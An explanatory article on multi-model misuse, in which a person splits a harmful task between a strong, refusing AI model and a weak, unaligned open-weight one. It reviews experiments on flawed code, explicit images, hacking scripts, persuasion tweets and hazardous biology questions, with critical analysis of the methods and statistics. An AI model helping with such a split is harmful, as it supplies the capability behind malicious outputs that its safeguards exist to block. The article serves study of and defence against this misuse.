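# Splitting harmful work between a strong aligned AI model and a weak unaligned one

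## What does it mean to split harmful work between two models?

In multi-model misuse, a person does harm by dividing a job among several artificial intelligence (AI) models, none of which would complete it alone. The simplest case uses a highly capable model that refuses harmful requests and a less capable one that refuses nothing. The person gives the capable model the difficult but harmless parts of the job, gives the other model the easy but malicious parts, and combines the results. In *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models*, Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt (2025) described this division of labour and tested it in experiments. They concluded that even a perfectly aligned model can enable misuse without producing a malicious output.

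The strong model is the more capable of the two, and people usually reach it through its provider's service. Its developer safeguards it by training it to refuse harmful requests, filtering prompts and outputs, and monitoring use. The weak model usually runs on the person's own machine. It is often an open-weight model, which means that anyone can download its parameters (the numbers that determine how it behaves), after which its developer cannot monitor its use or withdraw it. "Strong" and "weak" compare two models that a person can use at the same time, so a model that counts as weak this year may outperform a strong model from a few years ago.

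It is reasonable to expect that someone with a harmful aim will have access to both a strong aligned model and a weak unaligned one. Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025) gave two reasons in *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*. First, open-weight models had historically trailed proprietary ones on benchmarks by at least six months, although the gap was closing. Second, a modest amount of further training removes an open-weight model's refusals, so the weak model's own safety training offers little protection.

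The strong model could do the whole job but refuses, while the weak model complies but produces something that doesn't work. A developer who tested either one alone would find little to worry about. The paper's title uses "safe" in this sense. Jones and colleagues count a model as safe with respect to a malicious task if it fails to accomplish that task itself, which follows how developers have traditionally tested their models. The definition treats a model that refuses the same as one that lacks the skill, and it doesn't cover what happens when someone uses the two together.

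### The threat model

In computer security, a threat model states what an attacker wants, what the attacker can use and what counts as success. Jones and colleagues begin theirs with a set of models, *M*. Each model *m* in *M* turns a prompt *x* into an output *o* = *m*(*x*). A test *r* gives *r*(*o*) = 1 if *o* is the harmful output the attacker wants and *r*(*o*) = 0 otherwise.

At each turn *n*, the person reviews the transcript of earlier models, prompts and outputs, chooses a model *m*ₙ and a prompt *x*ₙ, and gets the output *o*ₙ = *m*ₙ(*x*ₙ). They succeed if *r*(*o*ₙ) = 1. Otherwise they take another turn, and they fail if they have not succeeded after *N* turns.

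The person succeeds if one output passes the test, and that output can come from the weak model even if every output of the strong model scores 0. If *M* contains only one model, or several copies of it, the definition reduces to whether someone can misuse that model. A second model helps only if it is good at something the first is not. The obvious differences are in refusal and capability, but Jones and colleagues note that models could also complement each other because they have different tools, information or specialisations. The test is narrower than the everyday sense of harm because it applies only to the output, not to whether anyone uses it.

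The threat model must also assume that the person lacks the skill or time to produce the harmful output unaided. Otherwise they could paste the output into any model and ask for a copy. They would then "succeed" with one model as well as with two, and comparing one model with a pair would teach us nothing. Jones and colleagues name two situations where the assumption holds. In one, the person wants to automate the misuse, so they have to fix a single procedure in advance and cannot apply their own judgment to each case. In the other, the models are better than any human at the task. The experiments in the paper mostly concern automation.

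Brown and colleagues handle the same problem by assuming that the person does not know the answer to the task. In their experiments, a small, weak model both divides the task and combines the results, so that no human expertise contributes. They also suggest that a weak model can serve as a cheap, imperfect substitute for a non-expert human. If so, the two-model experiments also give some information about what a novice could do with a strong model's help, though how much depends on how closely the weak model resembles a novice.

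### A numerical example

Suppose a task has a hard but harmless part and an easy but malicious part, and both have to succeed. In this invented example, the strong model solves the hard part 90% of the time and always refuses the malicious part. The weak model solves the hard part 5% of the time and the malicious part 80% of the time.

If success on one part doesn't affect the chance of success on the other, the chance of completing the task is the product of the two rates. The strong model alone gets 0.90 × 0 = 0%. The weak model alone gets 0.05 × 0.80 = 4%. If the person sends the hard part to the strong model and the malicious part to the weak one, the pair gets 0.90 × 0.80 = 72%.

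The misuse uplift is the success rate on harmful tasks with the strong model's help minus the rate with the weak model alone. Here it is 72% minus 4%, or 68 percentage points. Brown and colleagues use the same measure, because without the strong model the person would have used the weak one alone.

If the malicious part is also hard, so that the weak model solves it only 5% of the time, the pair's success rate falls to 0.90 × 0.05 = 4.5%, because the strong model's capability does not help with the part it refuses. If instead both parts are easy, so that the weak model solves each of them 80% of the time, the weak model alone succeeds 64% of the time. The pair still succeeds 72% of the time, but the weak model could achieve most of that without the strong one.

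| Task | Strong model alone | Weak model alone | Pair | Misuse uplift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless part hard, malicious part easy | 0% | 4% | 72% | 68 points |
| Both parts hard | 0% | 0.25% | 4.5% | 4.25 points |
| Both parts easy | 0% | 64% | 72% | 8 points |

Let *s* be the strong model's success rate on the harmless part, *w* the weak model's rate on that same part, and *v* the weak model's rate on the malicious part. The pair succeeds at the rate *sv* and the weak model alone at the rate *wv*, so the uplift from routing, which means sending each subtask to the model best suited to it, is *v*(*s* − *w*). This uplift is large only when the strong model is much better at the harmless part and the weak model is good at the malicious part.

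The formula also shows why it matters how researchers report a gain. In the first two rows of the table, the pair succeeds 18 times as often as the weak model alone, but its success rate is 72% in one row and 4.5% in the other. A plain-language summary of *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* mentions improvements "by a factor of ten" in some cases, but the success rate after a gain of that size could be high or low.

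More time allows more attempts. A weak model that succeeds 4% of the time has about a 64% chance of succeeding at least once in 25 independent attempts. A patient person who can tell a working result from a broken one may therefore not need the strong model, which is one reason the threat model has a limit of *N* turns. Brown and colleagues make a related point about speed. Someone who can run a model at only one token (a word or piece of a word) per second gains a good deal from a provider that runs the same model at a hundred. The provider's service then offers uplift even though it contains no knowledge that the person's own copy lacks.

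So far the example has assumed that the finished parts always fit together. In practice someone has to combine them into a working whole, and when the process is automatic that job falls to the weak model. If it succeeds half the time, the pair's success rate falls from 72% to 36%. The parts may also not be independent. A weak model that does well on a malicious addition to its own simple work may do worse when it has to fit the same addition into a long and sophisticated answer from a strong model. Russinovich, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026) found in *Divide, Consult, Conquer* that help from a strong model amplifies a weak model's ability to reason but does not replace it, which suggests that the weak model's own ability still matters.

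Jones and colleagues distinguish manual decomposition, where a human sees a natural way to break up the task, from automated decomposition, where the weak model proposes harmless tasks related to the harmful one. The strong model solves the related tasks, and the weak model consults those solutions while it attempts the original task itself. Unlike in the example, the strong model may then produce no part of the final product, but its solutions raise the weak model's success rate.

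### How this differs from similar techniques

The best-known way to misuse a strong model is a jailbreak, which *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel et al., 2026) defines as a prompt crafted to bypass a system's safeguards and obtain outputs that the system would normally refuse to provide. A person who splits harmful work between two models does not need to bypass the strong model's safeguards, because the strong model receives harmless requests and answers them as its developer intended. The split would therefore work even if the strong model were impossible to jailbreak.

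The difference also affects measurement. Maple and colleagues test one system at a time with single prompts and count how often its responses violate a safety standard. A strong model that handled only the harmless half of a job would produce no violation to count. The benchmark was built for a different purpose, and a good score on it is not evidence about combinations of models. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) likewise lists jailbreaks, breaking harmful tasks into steps, and modifying the model itself as separate ways around safeguards.

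None of this shows that splitting the work is the most effective form of misuse. Jones and colleagues did not try every available jailbreak, and they acknowledge that a better one might have succeeded more often than a pair of models on some of their tasks. Their claim is that a person of fixed ability could still combine models if jailbreaks became too difficult or stopped working.

Decomposition means breaking a task into subtasks, solving them separately and combining the answers. It is a broader idea than multi-model misuse, because a person can do it with a single model. But if that model is strong and aligned, every request has to be acceptable to it, so an openly malicious step stops the work unless the person can do that step without help. Adding a weak unaligned model widens the range of possible tasks, because the plan can then include openly malicious steps as long as they are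 easy.

To test whether the second model caused any gain, Jones and colleagues also broke up each task and gave all the pieces to one model. In the numerical example, this control would leave the strong model at 0% and the weak model at 4%, so the jump to 72% comes from the pairing. In the experiments, too, pairs generally did better than single models given the same pieces.

A system that passes requests from one model to another is not suspicious in itself, because many ordinary products do this. To save money, a company might send simple questions to a small, cheap model and difficult ones to an expensive model, though the expensive model would have answered the simple questions too. In multi-model misuse, the person sorts subtasks both by difficulty and by whether the strong model would refuse them.

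### Origins of the idea

The worry that harmful work can be split into innocent-looking steps is older than language models. *LLM Censorship* (Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues, 2023) credits Isaac Asimov with a similar loophole in his Three Laws of Robotics, in which several robots together poison a human being through acts that each seem innocent to the robot performing them. The paper applies this idea to a single language model with filters on its outputs, and argues that a user could assemble forbidden material from permitted answers. It acknowledges as a limitation that the user has to know how the pieces fit together, and that someone who knows this may already have most of what they wanted.

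Jones and colleagues built directly on this argument in a 2024 preprint. They added the weak model, which can take on the openly malicious steps, and showed that it could also do some of the planning and assembly that Glukhov and colleagues had left to a knowledgeable user. In 2025 Glukhov, Han and colleagues returned to the single-model problem in *Breach by a Thousand Leaks*, presented at the International Conference on Learning Representations, and argued that making models robust to adversarial prompts is not enough to make them safe. The paper by Jones and colleagues appeared in the proceedings of the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) that July, with an explicit definition of a safe model that the preprint lacked.

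## Does the pair achieve more than either model alone?

On most of the tasks Jones and colleagues tried, a pair of models succeeded more often than either model alone, by anywhere from a few percentage points to about 40. They tested four kinds of harmful output: code with a deliberate security flaw, sexually explicit images, scripts for hacking into computers, and tweets meant to turn particular users against a politician.

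The researchers ran these experiments in April and May 2024, and the models are now old. The strong language models were Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku, Sonnet and Opus, in order of increasing capability. The strong image model was OpenAI's DALL-E 3. The weak language models were Meta's Llama 2 with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters (7B, 13B and 70B), and Mistral AI's small Mistral 7B and larger Mixtral 8x7B. The weak image model was Stable Diffusion v1.5.

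The figures below describe what pairs could do in 2024, and later work has tested newer models. Nobody can now repeat the experiments exactly through the original services. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* lists Claude 3 Sonnet as retired from the company's developer platforms in July 2025, Opus in January 2026 and Haiku in April 2026, though paying subscribers can still use Opus in Anthropic's chat service. OpenAI's *Deprecations* lists shutdown dates of March 2026 for the version of GPT-4 that graded most of the results and May 2026 for DALL-E 3.

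### How the experiments worked

For the flawed code and the images, the researchers chose the split themselves, in advance, and applied it to every example. The strong model produced a complicated but harmless piece of work, and the weak model then altered it to make it harmful.

The hacking script and tweet tasks had no obvious place to divide the work, so the researchers used automated decomposition, in which the weak model proposes harmless tasks related to the harmful one. Each attempt used three of these harmless tasks and took five requests, three to the strong model and two to the weak one. The weak model had to write the entire final output, whereas in the code and image tasks it could keep most of what the strong model produced.

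The researchers tested each model alone in two ways to find out whether pairing helped. In the single-shot baseline, one model received the whole harmful task in a single request. In the single-model decomposition baseline, one model carried out every step of the split alone.

The single-shot baseline is not enough, because a weak model may improve simply by working in steps or consulting related examples, even ones it wrote itself. Comparing the pair only with that baseline would credit the strong model with this improvement. In the persuasion test, for example, Mistral 7B succeeded with 47.3% of its tweets when given the task in one request, and with 68.0% when it split the task and did every part itself. When Claude 3 Opus solved the related tasks, the rate was 71.7%. Splitting the task therefore accounted for about 21 points of the 24-point gain, and using the strong model added only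 about 4.

Splitting the task can also worsen performance. On the code task, Mistral 7B fell from 24.3% to 17.0%, and Mixtral from 25.3% to 16.3%, when each had to edit its own first draft instead of writing the flawed program directly. The misuse uplift in the table below is measured against the weak model's better baseline, which is the fair comparison.

The image task has no baseline in which DALL-E 3 carries out both steps, because its service did not allow editing at the time. This probably matters little, since DALL-E 3 produced almost no explicit images when the researchers requested them directly.

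### What the pairs achieved

The table gives success rates in percent for one pair on each task. The strong model's column shows the better of its baselines.

| Task | Weak and strong model | Weak model, one request | Weak model, task split | Strong model alone | Pair | Misuse uplift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flawed code | Llama 2 70B, Claude 3 Opus | 2.0 ± 0.8 | 3.3 ± 1.0 | 0.0 | 42.7 ± 2.9 | 39 points |
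| Explicit images, unrealistic scenes | Stable Diffusion v1.5, DALL-E 3 | 2.0 ± 1.4 | 2.0 ± 1.4 | 0.0 | 30.0 ± 4.6 | 28 points |
| Hacking scripts | Mixtral 8x7B, Claude 3 Opus | 10.8 ± 2.7 | 8.5 ± 2.4 | 1.5 ± 1.1 | 21.5 ± 3.6 | 11 points |
| Tweets for one user | Mistral 7B, Claude 3 Opus | 47.3 ± 2.9 | 68.0 ± 2.7 | 0.0 | 71.7 ± 2.6 | 4 points |
| Tweets for two users at once | Mistral 7B, Claude 3 Opus | 17.7 ± 2.2 | 25.3 ± 2.5 | 0.0 | 33.7 ± 2.7 | 8 points |

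The errors are one standard deviation. They match the formula √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), where *p* is the success rate and *n* the number of outputs, so they reflect chance in which tasks were in the set and leave out mistakes in grading. They are probably a little too small for the code and the tweets, because outputs that share a programming problem or a target are unlikely to be fully independent. The 300 code examples came from only 100 problems, each with three possible flaws, and the tweets came in threes aimed at the same target.

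The code result is far too large to be chance. Llama 2 70B with Opus produced 128 successful programs out of 300, against 10 for Llama 2 70B alone and none for Opus alone. Opus failed because it refused every time. Llama 2 70B also refused 46% of the single requests, so its low score there partly reflects unwillingness. But when it carried out both steps of the split itself, it refused only 3% of the time and still succeeded just 3.3% of the time. In that baseline it mostly lacked the skill to write a working program, and the strong model supplied that skill.

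The image task used three sets of 100 captions, all describing adults. The pair succeeded on 14.0 ± 3.5% of captions about everyday activities, against 4.0 ± 2.0% for the better baseline. The rates were 30.0% and 2.0% for unrealistic scenes, such as lunch in space, and 54.0 ± 5.0% and 12.0 ± 3.2% for yoga on a beach. The researchers worded their requests somewhat differently for each set, so scene difficulty may not fully explain why the rates differ. In all three sets, Stable Diffusion alone tended to make unrealistic pictures and ignore parts of the caption. When paired, DALL-E 3 made a picture that followed the caption, and Stable Diffusion could then alter it without spoiling much of it.

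The evidence is weaker for the hacking scripts. Mixtral with Opus solved 28 of the 130 tasks, against 14 for Mixtral alone. That difference is about 2.4 times the combined standard error, so it is unlikely to be due to chance, though it could be. The pair still failed on nearly four in five tasks. Mistral 7B did best with Sonnet, solving 6.2% of tasks against 2.3% alone, but that is a difference of only five scripts. Even where the gain from pairing was small, the models working alone failed for the expected reasons. Sonnet and Opus refused at least 96% of the tasks, while the weak models refused less than 1% and mostly failed because they weren't capable enough.

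In the persuasion test, the models wrote three tweets for each of 100 combinations of a user and a politician, and three more for each of 100 combinations of two users and a politician. A tweet succeeded if the target would both engage with it and think worse of the politician. The test covered only Mistral 7B and Opus, because the users' tweet histories made the prompts so long that the researchers quickly hit usage limits on the strong models.

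With one target user, the pair's 71.7% is too close to the 68.0% of Mistral 7B alone to show any benefit. With two users, the gap is about 2.3 times the combined error. Jones and colleagues describe this as a rise "from a 5% improvement to 33%" and conclude that pairing matters more on harder tasks. Those percentages are relative; in percentage points, the uplift grew from about 4 to about 8. The conclusion fits the formula for uplift, *v*(*s* − *w*), since a strong model can add little if the weak model can already do the single-user task, but two versions of one task are limited evidence for it.

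### Does success rise with the quality of the models?

Jones and colleagues argue that pairs succeed more often as either model improves, and they predict that the risk will grow as people switch to better models. The evidence is fullest for the code task, because the researchers tried all fifteen pairings of weak and strong model. The table shows the success rates in percent and the share of outputs that counted as refusals when the weak model worked with Opus. The errors on the pairs' success rates are 0.7 to 1.8 percentage points for the two smaller Llama 2 models and 2.5 to 2.9 points for the other three weak models.

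| Weak model | Alone (better baseline) | With Haiku | With Sonnet | With Opus | Refusals with Opus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.0 | 11.0 | 8.0 | 10.0 | 45.0 |
| Llama 2 13B | 0.0 | 2.3 | 1.3 | 4.0 | 83.7 |
| Llama 2 70B | 3.3 | 39.0 | 39.3 | 42.7 | 1.7 |
| Mistral 7B | 24.3 | 42.0 | 40.0 | 49.7 | 0.0 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 25.3 | 24.3 | 29.7 | 31.3 | 0.0 |

The choice of strong model made little difference here. Four of the five weak models did best with Opus, the evidence the researchers cite, but most of the margins are small. Llama 2 70B reached 39.0% with Haiku and 42.7% with Opus, a gap no larger than the combined error. Mistral 7B shows the clearest sign of a trend, rising from 42.0% with Haiku to 49.7% with Opus. One likely reason for the small difference is that Haiku could already write most of the harmless programs, which the researchers set at the level of an advanced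 programming class, so *s* in the uplift formula may have been close to its ceiling.

The choice of weak model mattered much more, but the more capable model did not always do better. Llama 2 70B succeeded about ten times as often as Llama 2 13B, yet 13B did worse than the smaller 7B. The researchers attribute 13B's lower success rate to refusals, and their figures support this. Working with Opus, 13B gave about 49 answers that did not count as refusals and had 12 successes, roughly a quarter. 7B gave about 165 such answers and had 30 successes, less than a fifth. So 13B seems to have done at least as well as 7B when it complied. This calculation is rough because the researchers counted any output that did not begin like a program as a refusal.

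A weak model must be both able and willing to do the malicious part. The three sizes of Llama 2 differ in both ability and willingness, so comparing their results cannot isolate the effect of greater ability.

Mixtral's results are harder to explain. Mixtral is larger than Mistral 7B, but the two scored about the same alone, and neither refused. With help from Opus, Mistral 7B doubled its success rate, while Mixtral gained only 6 points, which could be due to chance. With Haiku, Mixtral did slightly worse than alone. The 18-point difference between the two models' results with Opus is more than four times the combined error, and the paper does not explain it. A developer could not have predicted from the models' separate scores which would be more dangerous in a pair.

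Their order was reversed on the hacking scripts, where Mixtral with Opus succeeded 21.5 ± 3.6% of the time and Mistral 7B with Opus 5.4 ± 2.0%. The weak model's own skill may have mattered more here because it had to write the entire script, whereas the code task required only an edit. The effect of the strong model was again uncertain. Mixtral scored 17.7% with Haiku, 16.2% with Sonnet and 21.5% with Opus, and each of these differences is close to or within the combined error.

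Unlike Sonnet and Opus, Haiku sometimes complied with a hacking task, so the researchers could test it both as the helper and as the model that wrote the final script. As the writer, Haiku solved 14 of the 130 tasks when it did every step itself and 17 when Opus solved the related tasks. With Haiku as the helper, Mixtral went from 14 solved tasks to 23. Jones and colleagues conclude that developers should test a model with partners both more and less capable than itself. This advice is sensible, although neither gain is large enough to be certain of.

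The prediction that the risk will grow is plausible, but these experiments support only part of it. A weak model that is unable or unwilling to do its share severely limits what the pair can do. It is unclear how much a better strong model adds, because the three versions of Claude 3 are from the same generation and the code task may have been too easy to reveal differences between them.

### How reliable are the measurements?

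GPT-4 graded everything except the images. For the code task, it read each program and judged whether it would work without changes and whether it contained the intended flaw. Jones and colleagues acknowledge the reliance on GPT-4 for grading as a main limitation. They used it because they had about 12,000 outputs to label, security experts would have cost too much, and some of the researchers struggled to judge the code without a language model's help.

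They reply that an incapable judge would probably make similar mistakes about pairs and single models. If so, the real advantage is larger than the measured one. Suppose the judge passes a fraction *f* of the bad outputs and fails a fraction *g* of the good ones, at the same rates for pairs and single models. The measured gap is then (1 − *f* − *g*) times the true gap. If *f* is 5% and *g* is 20%, a true gap of 40 points would be measured as 30.

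The more serious possibility is that GPT-4 favours the output of pairs. The researchers think this unlikely, because the same weak model wrote the final scripts and tweets with and without help. They also did not test GPT-4 itself, since language models tend to rate their own writing highly, and they did not try to tune the outputs to its preferences. These points are less reassuring for the code task, where a pair's program may consist largely of the strong model's code. Such a program may look more professional, and GPT-4 may be more likely to judge that it works.

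Some of the strong model's programs may also have contained the listed flaw by accident, before the weak model changed anything. The paper doesn't give a success rate for the unedited programs, which would have shown how often this happened. It seems unlikely that either problem turned 3% into 43%, but the 42.7% figure is less certain than its error of 2.9 suggests.

The image results do not depend on GPT-4's judgement, because the researchers also labelled the images themselves and reached the same qualitative result. They saw the images in shuffled order and were not told which method had produced each one, though the blinding was imperfect because Stable Diffusion's own pictures were often recognisably worse.

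Another concern is whether the tasks resemble what a criminal would want done. Claude 3 Opus wrote the programming problems, the flaws and the hacking tasks, and another language model wrote the image captions. Jones and colleagues used generated tasks because they found no existing sets for the misuse they wanted to study, and human authors would have been expensive. They concede that the generated tasks vary somewhat less than tasks written by people, but argue that success rates well between 0% and 100% show enough variety to tell models apart. That is a fair response to the worry that the tasks were all alike, but it does not show that they are realistic. All the programming and hacking tasks, for instance, had to fit into a single script.

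The researchers also picked tasks they expected a pair to divide well. Their results show that such tasks exist but provide little evidence of how common they are. If most serious harm requires a step that is both malicious and difficult, the average uplift across all harmful work could be much smaller than 39 points.

The persuasion test is the furthest from real harm. GPT-4 simulated the users, predicting each one's reaction from a tweet history. The histories came from accounts that belonged to a Russian disinformation operation, so they did not record ordinary people's opinions. Jones and colleagues call the experiment entirely synthetic. They argue that an attacker would do the same with real users, and that testing manipulation on real people would have been wrong. This justifies the design, but the result still concerns GPT-4's predictions. It is better evidence that a strong model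 can help a weak one draw inferences from long texts than that the tweets would change anyone's mind.

Each model had one attempt at each task, at a setting that made its answers nearly the same every time. The experiments therefore measure the pair's advantage on a first attempt, and repeated attempts might narrow it.

Finally, the comparison with jailbreaks covered only light versions of two known techniques, which had limited success on the strong models. In the version of the paper published in 2025, Jones and colleagues call the omission of stronger ones "largely irrelevant". This is a sound defence of their main claim, which requires only that the pair does better than the same person could with one model. It does not show which method a real attacker would choose. Opus scored zero on the code task against weak attempts to get past its refusals, and a more skilled attacker might have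 got the flawed program from it directly.

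## Does the result hold for newer models?

Researchers have found the same effect with newer strong models, including OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. The gain still depends heavily on the weak model and can disappear when that model is already good at the task.

Brown and colleagues gave two reasons why most tests of misuse cannot reveal a gain from combining models. First, weak models can already do many of the tasks. Most of the models they tried on the chemical, biological and cybercrime parts of HarmBench, a widely used set of harmful requests, scored above 80% after a simple jailbreak. Second, strong models often answer the questions instead of refusing. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet answered more than 99.9% of the questions in the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), a multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge, so nobody would need a second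 model to get those answers.

The second problem also affects the hacking tasks from 2024. Claude 3 Sonnet and Opus refused nearly all of them, but Brown and colleagues note that Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o do not refuse the examples Jones and colleagues published. So a task that could show uplift with one generation of models may be useless for testing the next.

Brown and colleagues write the misuse uplift on a set of harmful tasks *T* as

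Δ(*T*) = *a*(*T*) − *b*(*T*)

where *a*(*T*) is the success rate with the strong model's help and *b*(*T*) is the weak model's own. If the weak model already completes 80% of the tasks, the uplift cannot exceed 20 points, however good the strong model is.

To leave room for uplift, Brown and colleagues looked for questions that weak models answered no better than by guessing and that strong models with safety training refused. A strong model without safety training also had to be able to answer them, because otherwise there would be no knowledge to extract.

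The researchers used GPT-4.1 to rewrite WMDP questions to be more harmful and more difficult. They kept a question only if three strong models agreed on the answer, Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet refused to answer it, and weak models got it wrong in at least four of five runs. About 1% of the candidates passed, leaving 50 questions on biology and 15 on cybersecurity. No questions passed when the researchers started from difficult mathematics or from the usual requests in jailbreak tests.

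### Fifty biology questions

The weak model in the main experiment was Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model from Alibaba. It broke each question into sub-questions, sent them to the strong model and chose a final answer from the replies. The table shows the percentage of questions answered correctly using this method, asking the strong model directly, and using the best of four jailbreaks.

| Strong model | Asked directly | Best of four jailbreaks | Pair |
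|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1.3 ± 1.0 | 18.7 ± 2.0 | 45.3 ± 2.5 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3.0 ± 0.2 | 46.7 ± 2.5 | 41.6 ± 2.1 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 15.0 ± 2.0 | 67.3 ± 3.0 | 52.8 ± 2.2 |
| o3-mini | 77.7 ± 1.9 | 86.1 ± 2.2 | 82.0 ± 2.0 |

The misuse uplift for GPT-5 was about 20 points, measured against the weak model alone. The weak model scored close to 25%, the rate expected from guessing on questions with four options. The rise from 1.3% to 45.3% overstates the uplift because the 1.3% is GPT-5's score alone, which was low because it refused and refusals count as wrong answers.

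Even that may overstate how much GPT-5 helped. When Qwen2.5-7B split the questions and answered every sub-question itself, it scored about 28% to 33%, depending on the number of sub-questions. GPT-5 added roughly 12 to 18 points over this baseline.

With only 50 questions, each one is worth 2 points. The reported error of 2.5 points probably reflects variation between repeated runs on the same questions. For a different set of 50 questions of the same kind, the standard error could be as large as 7 points. The GPT-5 result would be shaky on its own, but the pair also beat the weak model when each of the other six strong models took GPT-5's place.

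Refusals considerably reduced the uplift but did not eliminate it, and the pair gained least with the models that refused most. The pair reached 82.0% with o3-mini, an OpenAI model that answered most of the questions when asked directly. It stayed below 50% with GPT-5 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, although GPT-5 is much more capable than o3-mini.

GPT-5 answered only 48.3% of the sub-questions, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 42.0%. Either the weak model often failed to produce harmless sub-questions, or the strong models refused some that were harmless. Some of the paper's sample sub-questions, which are about cybersecurity, still refer to a harmful purpose. If a strong model answers one of those, its safeguards have failed just as they do when it answers a harmful request directly. The experiment therefore only partly matches the case Jones and colleagues described, in which all of the strong model's work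 is harmless.

The results also help answer how a pair compares with better jailbreaks, which the 2024 experiments left open. Each method could make at most twelve requests to the strong model per question. The best jailbreak beat the basic pairing with six of the seven strong models. The exception was GPT-5, which resisted jailbreaks best. A refined version of the pairing beat the basic one with most of the models and reached 50.6% with GPT-5.

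Brown and colleagues also found that GPT-4.1, which answers the original WMDP questions directly, was less accurate when they split these questions up. This is probably because the strong model no longer sees the whole question and the weak model has to put the answer together. The drop in accuracy also makes it unlikely that the pairs' success on the refused questions came from splitting helping the models to reason.

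### Answering questions and doing harm

No expert confirmed the answers. An answer counted as correct if DeepSeek-V3, Qwen3 and GPT-4.1 had all chosen it, so any mistake the three models shared would have become part of the answer key, and a strong model that made the same mistake would have earned credit for it. However, some evidence suggests that the questions test real ability. Across ten models that rarely refuse, the ranking on the new questions closely matched the ranking on established biology tests (a rank correlation of 0.94, where 1 is a perfect match). The correlation for the biology part of WMDP was 0.11.

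Answering a multiple-choice question correctly is still far from causing harm. The model only has to recognise the right option, while someone who wanted to cause harm with biology would have to know which questions to ask and would need materials, equipment and practical skill. The experiment measures whether a weak model can get knowledge from a strong one despite refusals. It does not estimate how much more likely an attack becomes.

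The gain was also smaller on the 15 cybersecurity questions. Brown and colleagues say this is partly because all the models refused those questions less often.

### What happens when the weak model is better

Qwen2.5-7B was far behind the best open-weight models of 2025. Brown and colleagues repeated the biology test with larger models. The results for three of them appear below in percent, with errors of 2 to 6 points.

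| Weak model | Alone | With GPT-5 | With Gemini 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 34 | 71 | 81 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 68 | 78 | 88 |
| Qwen3 235B | 73 | 73 | 85 |

These pairs did much better than the pair with Qwen2.5-7B, but less of their performance came from the strong model. GPT-5 added 10 points to Qwen2.5 72B's score and had no measurable effect on Qwen3 235B's. A Qwen3 model had also helped to fix the answer key, which may have raised Qwen3 235B's score without GPT-5 and so made the uplift look smaller.

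The 37-point gain for Llama 3.1 405B is probably too high as a measure of the knowledge GPT-5 added. Brown and colleagues say that Llama scored low on its own because it refused many questions. Someone who trained it further to stop refusing might get much of the same improvement without GPT-5. Llama 2 70B posed a similar problem in 2024, when it refused almost half of the single requests on the code task.

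### Weak models that direct stronger agents

Newer systems can also work as agents, carrying out a series of steps with software tools instead of giving one answer. In *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026) built a system in which a weak model, OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b, directs several stronger gpt-5.2 agents. The weak model received a whole security exercise and gave parts of it to separate agents, none of which saw the full task. They built the system mainly to test a way of detecting such misuse.

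The researchers tested the models on ten hard exercises from Cybench, a collection of tasks from professional-level security competitions. Alone, gpt-oss-120b solved none of them. When it directed gpt-5.2, it solved 36.7% in one version of the experiment and 40.0% in another. A third version reached only 20.0%, so the result depends on the set-up.

This result is good evidence that a weak model can organise work it cannot do itself, but poor evidence about refusal, because gpt-5.2 was willing to attempt the exercises. It solved 44.4% on an overlapping set of twelve when the researchers gave it the whole task. Concealing the purpose of each part also made little difference, and the 40.0% came from the version without concealment. Jones and colleagues would not count gpt-5.2 as safe on these exercises, since it could solve many of them directly.

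In the same experiment, GLM-5, a more recent open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, gained little or nothing from directing gpt-5.2. It solved nine of the ten exercises alone. When it directed gpt-5.2, it solved nine in one version and all ten in the other.

### Tests with GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8

Russinovich and colleagues came closest to repeating the original design with models from 2026. They paired GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 with versions of four open-weight models, of 12 to 31 billion parameters, that no longer refuse requests. The weak model did the work and could consult the strong one. The tasks came from Cybench and from BountyBench, in which a model has to exploit known flaws in real software projects.

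A task counted only if the strong model could solve it but refused it under the rules of the test, and the weak model failed it in up to three attempts without help. The weak model had the same supporting software in those attempts as it did later. Like the single-model baselines of 2024, this control separates the strong model's contribution from other improvements.

The table shows how many of these tasks each weak model solved once it could consult the strong one.

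| Weak model | Cybench, GPT-5.5 | Cybench, Opus 4.8 | BountyBench, GPT-5.5 | BountyBench, Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-31B | 8 of 14 | 7 of 9 | 3 of 9 | 2 of 3 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 6 of 16 | 4 of 11 | 0 of 9 | 1 of 4 |
| Muse-Glimmer-30B | 6 of 21 | 6 of 15 | 0 of 22 | 0 of 13 |
| Gemma-4-12B | 2 of 21 | 4 of 15 | 2 of 15 | 1 of 8 |

The percentages in the paper are shares of these selected tasks, so they look larger than uplift over a whole test. Gemma-4-31B succeeded on 8 of 14 selected tasks, or 57%, but those eight are about 19% of the 43 tasks in the Cybench set. On BountyBench, its three successes with GPT-5.5 are 7% of the 43 tasks the researchers could score.

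Chance may also explain some of the successes, because the weak model got up to three more attempts at tasks it had already failed. If it had a 20% chance of success on each attempt, it would fail three times in a row about half the time, and after those failures it would still have about a 50% chance of succeeding at least once in three more attempts. Muse-Glimmer failed completely on BountyBench, which suggests that extra attempts alone achieve little on those tasks, but they could matter more on Cybench.

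As in 2024, the weak models' scores on their own did not predict how well they would do in a pair. Gemma-4-31B and Qwen3.6-27B each solved 14 of the 43 BountyBench tasks without help. With GPT-5.5, Gemma-4-31B solved three more tasks, while Qwen3.6-27B solved no additional ones. Muse-Glimmer queried the strong models often, but on one task the researchers examined closely, it repeatedly sent questions about files the strong model could not access.

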